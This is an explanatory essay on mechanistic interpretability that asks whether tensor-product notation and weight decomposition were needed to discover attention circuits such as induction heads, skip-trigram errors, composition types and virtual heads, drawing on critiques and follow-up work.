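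One prompt was an induction task, which the model completed with "Sue": "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". One large term in the attention score matched "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, as the textbook account of induction predicts. Another matched "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The cross terms between the two were weak, so at least two separate products contributed to the score. In a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, the team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. A test on random tokens could not have revealed this second match, because it depends on text that names an aunt or uncle.

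When the team asked the model whether a banana is yellow, the decomposition showed that some heads multiplied colour features in the query by banana features in the key. The team had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Pairing yellow with banana raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, and pairing red with banana did the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

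"Consistency heads" come closest to a parallel discovery. Kamath and colleagues note that another group had found these heads in open models by edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching individual connections. The two groups used different models and methods, but their heads seem to do similar work. Kamath and colleagues add that other researchers had used patching to study query–key products in binding, multiple-choice questions and the name circuit.

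### Was the tensor needed, or has nobody tried?

Nobody appears to have recovered the negation circuit, or any other feature from a model with bilinear MLP layers, by ablation, patching or probing (training a simple classifier to read a property from activations). The sparse autoencoder is a partial exception because it found the output feature from activations alone. The tensor then showed which inputs combine to produce that feature.

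Products are hard to find by intervention, in attention as well as in MLPs, because single ablations give misleading results and a blind search through pairs takes more compute as the number of features grows. People have still found products in attention this way, usually by choosing a task that suggested which two things to vary. Someone curious about how a model handles "not good" could have done the same in an MLP, so the tensor may not have been necessary.

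The other explanation, that few people have looked, has better evidence. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers and says that getting a bilinear one means training a model from scratch. That overstates the difficulty a little, since Pearce and colleagues converted the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama by gradually removing the nonlinear function during 400 million tokens of further training, and its loss rose by only about 0.05. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes full bilinear transformers as performing comparably to standard ones. But people generally train such models to decompose their weights. They have the tensor from the start and little reason to search by ablation, while people who prefer ablation mostly study models that others already use.

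The negation circuit would be a good test of this. A researcher who had not read about it could take the six-layer model, remove the active features one at a time and in pairs at each "not", and record how the output feature changes. Apart from autoencoder errors and the effects of normalisation, the results have to agree with the entries of Q. But the researcher might not recognise the circuit in a list of 435 pairs without first arranging them in a matrix.

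## Which results needed the algebra, and did any need the tensor symbols?

Researchers who searched by intervention usually began with something a model does, such as repeating a name, and looked for the components responsible. For several results in the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues instead started from a formula for a small transformer and worked out what such a model must do, what it can't do and how its heads can combine. No intervention study set out to find these results, so if any results needed the algebra, these probably did.

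### A mistake that a single head cannot avoid

Consider a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let M be its OV circuit, the table of how each attended token changes each logit. When the head at position i attends to the token t_j at position j, it adds this amount to the logit of token c:

```
A_ij · M[c, t_j]
```

The current word, "in" or "at", affects only the first factor, and the predicted word affects only the second. Suppose the head gives "keep" 0.6 of its attention from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and M raises "mind" by 5 and "bay" by 4. (These numbers are invented.) The head then makes four contributions:

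| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| keep … at | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The 3.0 and the 1.6 are the desired entries. Attention weights can't be negative, so both desired entries are positive only if both attention weights and both entries of M are positive, which makes the two unwanted entries positive as well. Training can't remove this error from the head. It can only assign the two phrases to different heads or use another path to lower the score of "bay" after "in".

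Elhage and colleagues found such errors by sorting the largest entries in the expanded tables of their one-layer models. They admit that the printed examples are slightly cherry-picked but say similar ones are very common. Someone who could only run the model would have had about 125 trillion combinations of three tokens to try, while a head's two tables have about 5 billion entries in total. Finding the errors therefore depended on the decomposition, although a person still had to recognise "keep in bay" as bad English, since nothing in the weights marks it as a mistake.

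The symbol ⊗ was unnecessary. The indexed formula separates the two factors as clearly as A ⊗ M does, and so does ordinary English. On AXRP, for example, Nanda explains that every destination gets the same information from a source and only the weight given to it can differ.

The argument is a proof for one head, and the tables confirmed it in toy models. Elhage and colleagues left open how much these errors harm a model's performance and whether they persist in larger models. Olah's summary of follow-up research, from February 2023, lists no work on either question.

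### Why one layer is not enough for induction

The claim that induction needs two layers also has a short proof, at least for the attention pattern. Compare two texts:

```
James Bond met Harry Potter because James
Harry Bond met James Potter because James
```

After the last "James", induction should predict "Bond" in the first text and "Potter" in the second. In a one-layer model, the score between the last "James" and an earlier position depends only on the two tokens and their positions. "Bond" is second in both texts and "Potter" is fifth in both, so each has the same score in both texts. A head that attends more to "Bond" than to "Potter" in the first text must do the same in the second.

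This proof needs only the fact that attention compares positions in pairs, so it requires neither matrix multiplication nor ⊗. It also explains an apparent exception in the one-layer models, the heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". Elhage and colleagues describe this as a special case in which one layer can imitate induction. It works because the token " Ralph" alone shows what should follow "R".

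The proof rules out an attention pattern, but not every one-layer model that could give the right answers. Attention weights sum to one, so a token that attracts attention takes it away from the others. Suppose one head always attends to position 2 and raises the logit of the token there. A second head lowers the same logit by the same amount, unless position 1 holds a copy of the current token, which draws the second head's attention away. The two heads cancel except when position 1 matches, and then the model predicts the token at position 2. With a pair of heads for every position, a one-layer model could in principle perform induction, but it would need about 4,000 heads for a 2,048-token context, while the two-layer circuit needs two.

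The impossibility claim is therefore better understood as a claim about model size, which is how theorists usually state such results. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved that a one-layer transformer with too few parameters can't do function composition, the task of applying one function to the result of another. This holds for any choice of weights, even with unlimited precision. Function composition chains two lookups, but induction needs only one, so the result doesn't transfer directly to induction.

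Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, studied a single lookup, which is closer to induction. They proved that small one-layer transformers can sometimes evaluate an arbitrary function at a given argument. The lookup would be easy if a single position held both "James" and "Bond", because one head could match the first and copy the second. Ordinary text puts them in different positions, so the induction circuit needs a previous-token head to bring them together.

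Experiments are consistent with the practical version of the claim. *Attention with Markov* reports on transformers trained on first-order Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, which estimated from the context how often each symbol follows another. Single-layer models could not form them. These models could learn the chain's transition probabilities directly, but often got stuck predicting symbols by their overall frequency. The smeared-key experiment tested the claim more directly. In it, one-layer models gained in-context learning once their keys included the preceding token.

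### Three ways for one head to use another

Nanda takes some credit for the names Q-, K- and V-composition, but Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, said the paper's explanation had left him "a little bit mystified". Nanda's example on the podcast is a sentence that begins "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Suppose earlier layers have marked the last word with "looking for a city" and the word "Tower" with "famous tourist destination" and "in Paris". A later head can then use "looking for a city" in its query, "famous tourist destination" in its key and "in Paris" in its value.

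To derive the division, let u be what an earlier head has added to the residual stream x. The later head's score is then

```
score(i, j) = (x_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + u_j)

            =   x_iᵀ W_QK x_j      no composition
              + u_iᵀ W_QK x_j      Q-composition
              + x_iᵀ W_QK u_j      K-composition
              + u_iᵀ W_QK u_j      both
```

The vector that the head moves splits in the same way, into W_OV x_j and W_OV u_j, and the second part is V-composition. Someone could get the same list from a diagram of an attention head, because the head has three inputs. The algebra adds a formula for computing what the composition does in each case.

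For the scores, Elhage and colleagues wrote each term as a triple product A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. With indices, it says

```
score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_k (A_q)_im (A_k)_jk · W[t_m, t_k]
```

Here W[t_m, t_k] is the entry of W for the tokens at positions m and k. In the induction term, Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W, the identity leaves only m = i, and a perfect previous-token head leaves only k = j − 1. Each sum has one term left, so the score is W[t_i, t_(j−1)], the familiar match between the current token and the token before the attended one.

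The indexed form also shows the effect of a first head that doesn't attend only to the previous token. If the head at position j gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the token at j itself, the score becomes 0.9 W[t_i, t_(j−1)] + 0.1 W[t_i, t_j]. The induction head then attends slightly to copies of the current token t_i as well as to the tokens that follow them. The first-layer head in the 2021 example model did give some attention to the token at its own position.

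Elhage and colleagues also proposed a term for longer matches that compares t_(i−1) with t_(j−2), using a previous-token head on the query side and a head that looks two tokens back on the key side. In "Agent James Bond met Uncle James Brown because Agent James", the basic induction term matches "Bond" and "Brown" equally, since both follow "James". The longer term matches only "Bond", because the token two places before it is "Agent". Redwood later showed experimentally that induction heads in a small model rely on longer matches. Saanum and Schulz found that some heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B also use the tokens before the current one to choose among several successors, while others favour the first or the last successor.

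The tensor symbol arguably makes this result harder to follow. A ⊗ W takes one array of vectors and returns another, but A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W takes two arrays and returns a table of scores, so readers must learn a second use of the symbol. Elhage and colleagues call the need for a six-dimensional tensor a "complicating factor". The indexed version has two more summation signs but needs no new definition.

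The expansion splits the attention scores exactly, but not the attention itself or the model's output. Suppose two terms each raise one position's score by 2, and the only other position has a score of zero. The head gives the first position 50 per cent of its attention with neither term, 88 per cent with one, and 98 per cent with both. Whichever term is added first appears to contribute 38 percentage points, and the other only 10. Jordan Taylor expands a two-layer model's output into ten kinds of term in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, and warns that the expansion isn't strictly true for this reason.

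Wang and colleagues confirmed, by patching the name circuit, that the three routes matter separately. The 2021 paper also claimed that its example model used only K-composition, but that claim did not hold after the composition scores were corrected.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition produces an object that no one would notice in a list of the model's parts. If a head with pattern A¹ and OV matrix W¹ passes its output through the values of a later head with A² and W², the mixed-product rule gives

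```
(A² ⊗ W²) · (A¹ ⊗ W¹) = A²A¹ ⊗ W²W¹
```

Two attention heads can combine into a virtual head, which has the form of a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. For example, two previous-token heads combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues speculated that this is why they often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. A head that finds the previous clause could similarly combine with one that finds the subject of a clause.

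GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 triples. A virtual head, which combines the effects of heads in different layers, could suit a small job that would leave most of an ordinary head's capacity unused, such as noting whether a text is in the first or third person.

The tensor symbol is probably most useful in this derivation, because it lets us combine the two heads without writing the input. But the matrix version is also one line, A²(A¹ X W¹ᵀ)W²ᵀ = (A²A¹) X (W²W¹)ᵀ, and Dong and colleagues had already written such products in their sum over paths.

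The decomposition was essential for testing whether virtual heads matter. Ordinary ablation removes an activation that the model computes, whereas a virtual head exists only after one expands the formula. Elhage and colleagues therefore designed a sequence of runs:

1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream, so that only the direct path reaches the logits.
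3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the heads' current ones. The logits now include paths through one head, but none through two. Save the new outputs.
4. Repeat, using the outputs from the previous run. Each repetition allows paths through one more head.

The change in loss from one run to the next measures what paths of each length contribute. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads contributed little. So the algebra led to the idea of virtual heads and also to an intervention that gave evidence they weren't important in that model. Elhage and colleagues still suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. Comparing them there is harder, because layer normalisation rescales paths through different layers by different amounts.

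### Where the algebra promised too much

Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) recommends the 2021 paper as a classic but warns that it somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny attention-only transformers. Nanda credits the warning to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and links to critiques.

Shlegeris objected to the claim that a one-layer model is an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the weights. He gave a counterexample in which a model must predict the last letter of four strings:

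```
A C Q → T        B C Q → F
A D Q → F        B D Q → T
```

An ensemble of skip-trigrams can't do this. Let g be how much the first letter favours T over F, and h how much the second letter does. Q is always the same, so we can count its effect as part of g. The two strings that end in T require g(A) + h(C) and g(B) + h(D) to be positive. The two that end in F require g(A) + h(D) and g(B) + h(C) to be negative. Both pairs add up to the same total, which can't be both positive and negative.

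A one-layer model with two heads can do it. Suppose the first head, attending from Q, scores B at 10, C and D at 5, and everything else at zero. Its OV circuit promotes T when the head attends to C and F when the head attends to D, and otherwise writes nothing. If the string begins with A, the head gives about 99 per cent of its attention to C or D and writes the right answer. If the string begins with B, B gets more than 99 per cent of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. A second head does the opposite and handles the strings that begin with B.

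The path expansion is still correct in this example. The mistake is to treat the attention weight A_ij as a property of two tokens, when the softmax makes it depend on every token the head could attend to. Elhage and colleagues noted this in a footnote, but A ⊗ M hides the whole softmax inside the letter A. If they had written the weight as a fraction, with all the other scores in the denominator, readers would have been less likely to overlook this dependence.

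Competition of this kind could also occur in real text. Shlegeris imagined a head that links related nouns in news articles but, in Python files, attends to keywords such as "def" and writes nothing. Its table of skip-trigrams would show the noun links but not that the head turns them off in code. Participants in a Redwood research programme checked how well skip-trigrams describe trained one-layer models, and Shlegeris reported that they do so somewhat but not excellently.

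Olah replied that he understands the example as skip-trigrams competing for attention. He compared them to proteins, where one that binds strongly can block another, but it still makes sense to say that each has a binding affinity. He said he had never meant the skip-trigrams to be independent of one another, but admitted he hadn't realised competition could produce this behaviour. On his account, the tables still describe what each head tends to do, but he concedes Shlegeris's main point that nobody can tell what an entry does in a given text without knowing which other tokens are there.

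The mistake may have misled Anthropic researchers who, in May 2023, published a toy task that they thought required heads to share work in a complicated way. It later turned out that one copying head and one head that suppresses copies could solve it perfectly. A commenter under *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that the researchers went wrong because they still thought of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams.

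Alexandre Variengien raised a different problem in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, which argues that people wrongly apply the two-head mechanism to every head that passes the behavioural test. He still thinks the textbook circuit is probably the best short description of the heads in the two-layer model. If one could keep only one path each for the queries, keys and values, the paths in that circuit would be the ones to keep. But he doesn't know whether this description is mostly true with details missing, or covers only a small part of what the heads do. A footnote adds that the Anthropic papers don't make the inference he criticises.

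Olah has responded to similar doubts by distinguishing a head that does several unrelated things from one whose single function people have described imprecisely. For example, a supposed golden-retriever detector may turn out to respond to floppy ears on any dog. The theory would be wrong, but the detector would still have a single function. He regards longer matches as a refinement of this kind, and points out that the 2021 paper introduced induction heads as a type of copying head, so some general copying should be expected. His evidence that most induction heads mainly do induction comes from informally looking at many random examples.

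The distinction works well for longer matches but less well for the head that Redwood found "parroting", because that behaviour doesn't depend on what came before the attended word. Either way, the dispute has little to do with the algebra. The induction term correctly describes one path, and experiments are needed to find out how much of a head's behaviour that path accounts for.

### How readers took to the notation

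On AXRP, Nanda advised anyone reading the 2021 paper to skip the tensor product notation. Filan and Nanda both liked the notation, but Nanda thought it caused too much confusion for what it offered. People Nanda had mentored understood most of the paper easily, but spent more effort on the tensor products, the eigenvalues and the "virtual weights" than on everything else together, and Nanda called all three "just not essential".

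The three belong to different parts of the mathematics. The eigenvalues are a statistic of the weights, while the virtual weights are part of the decomposition, because they are products of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. Nanda still recommends other parts of the decomposition. The 2024 reading list advises newcomers to engage deeply with QK and OV matrices, skip-trigram errors and the three kinds of composition, and to skim or skip tensor products and eigenvalues, which have "the worst effort per unit insight". The first version of the list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, gave the same advice.

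This is a teacher's judgement about how newcomers should spend their time. It shows that people can learn about the circuits without ⊗, but not whether the notation helped the original team think. Nanda also doubts parts of the decomposition itself, and told Filan that expanding every path in a network leads to a "godawful combinatorial explosion". Nanda thinks it is more sensible to pick out the few paths that connect things one can interpret.

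Tom Lieberum's experience suggests that the symbol was an obstacle for some capable readers. On publication day, he didn't understand why the tensor formula for attention was true, and within days he wrote a short explainer of it. He concluded that one can rewrite any product of three matrices ABC as a tensor product of the outer two acting on B (with a transpose, in the convention used here). A reader then corrected his definition of a tensor product.

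The notation can suggest connections that are less obvious in other forms. A convolution, the standard operation in image networks, applies the same weights at every position. Elhage and colleagues wrote it as

```
Σ_v A^v ⊗ W_v
```

where A^v always attends at a fixed distance v and W_v holds the weights for that distance. An attention layer is the same sum with patterns that depend on the text. This is an attractive way to see attention as a flexible kind of convolution. But they credit earlier researchers with exploring the equivalence in depth, so ⊗ wasn't needed to find it.

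### Did drawing the tensors reveal new circuits?

Diagrams avoid the difficulty of ⊗ by drawing each tensor as a shape with one line, or "leg", per index. A vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and summing the products. Readers can quickly see which operations move information between positions, because only the attention patterns touch the position leg.

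Taylor used such diagrams to expand a two-layer transformer and build the toy induction head. The diagrams make it easy to see that in V-composition the two attention patterns join end to end, whereas in Q- and K-composition the earlier head's output is used to calculate the later pattern. They would also make it harder to confuse a trace with a Frobenius norm, the mistake behind the composition-score bug, because the two have different diagrams. But Taylor set out to explain the circuits in the 2021 paper, and the work contains no new circuit from a trained model.

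Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, uses similar diagrams for models designed to be interpretable, such as concept bottlenecks, which must make their predictions through a layer of named concepts. Barbiero complains that equations give no view of a whole architecture and that flowcharts don't specify the operations. Each tensor diagram translates directly into einsum code. Barbiero drew the main components of Steerling-8B, an interpretable language model, and turned the drawing into 33 lines of code. The diagram showed that Steerling is designed as a residual model. A diagram of the architecture can't show learned circuits, because they depend on the values of the weights, which the diagram leaves out.

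### What later researchers kept

Circuits researchers have mostly kept the matrices and dropped the ⊗ symbol. Wang and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues, and Kamath and colleagues all used W_OV or W_QK with little or no need for ⊗, although the Anthropic team still used the term Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W in 2022. These are only a few papers, and nobody seems to have counted systematically. The tensors in bilinear layers are a separate matter because they are part of the model's weights, whether or not anyone writes an attention head as A ⊗ W.
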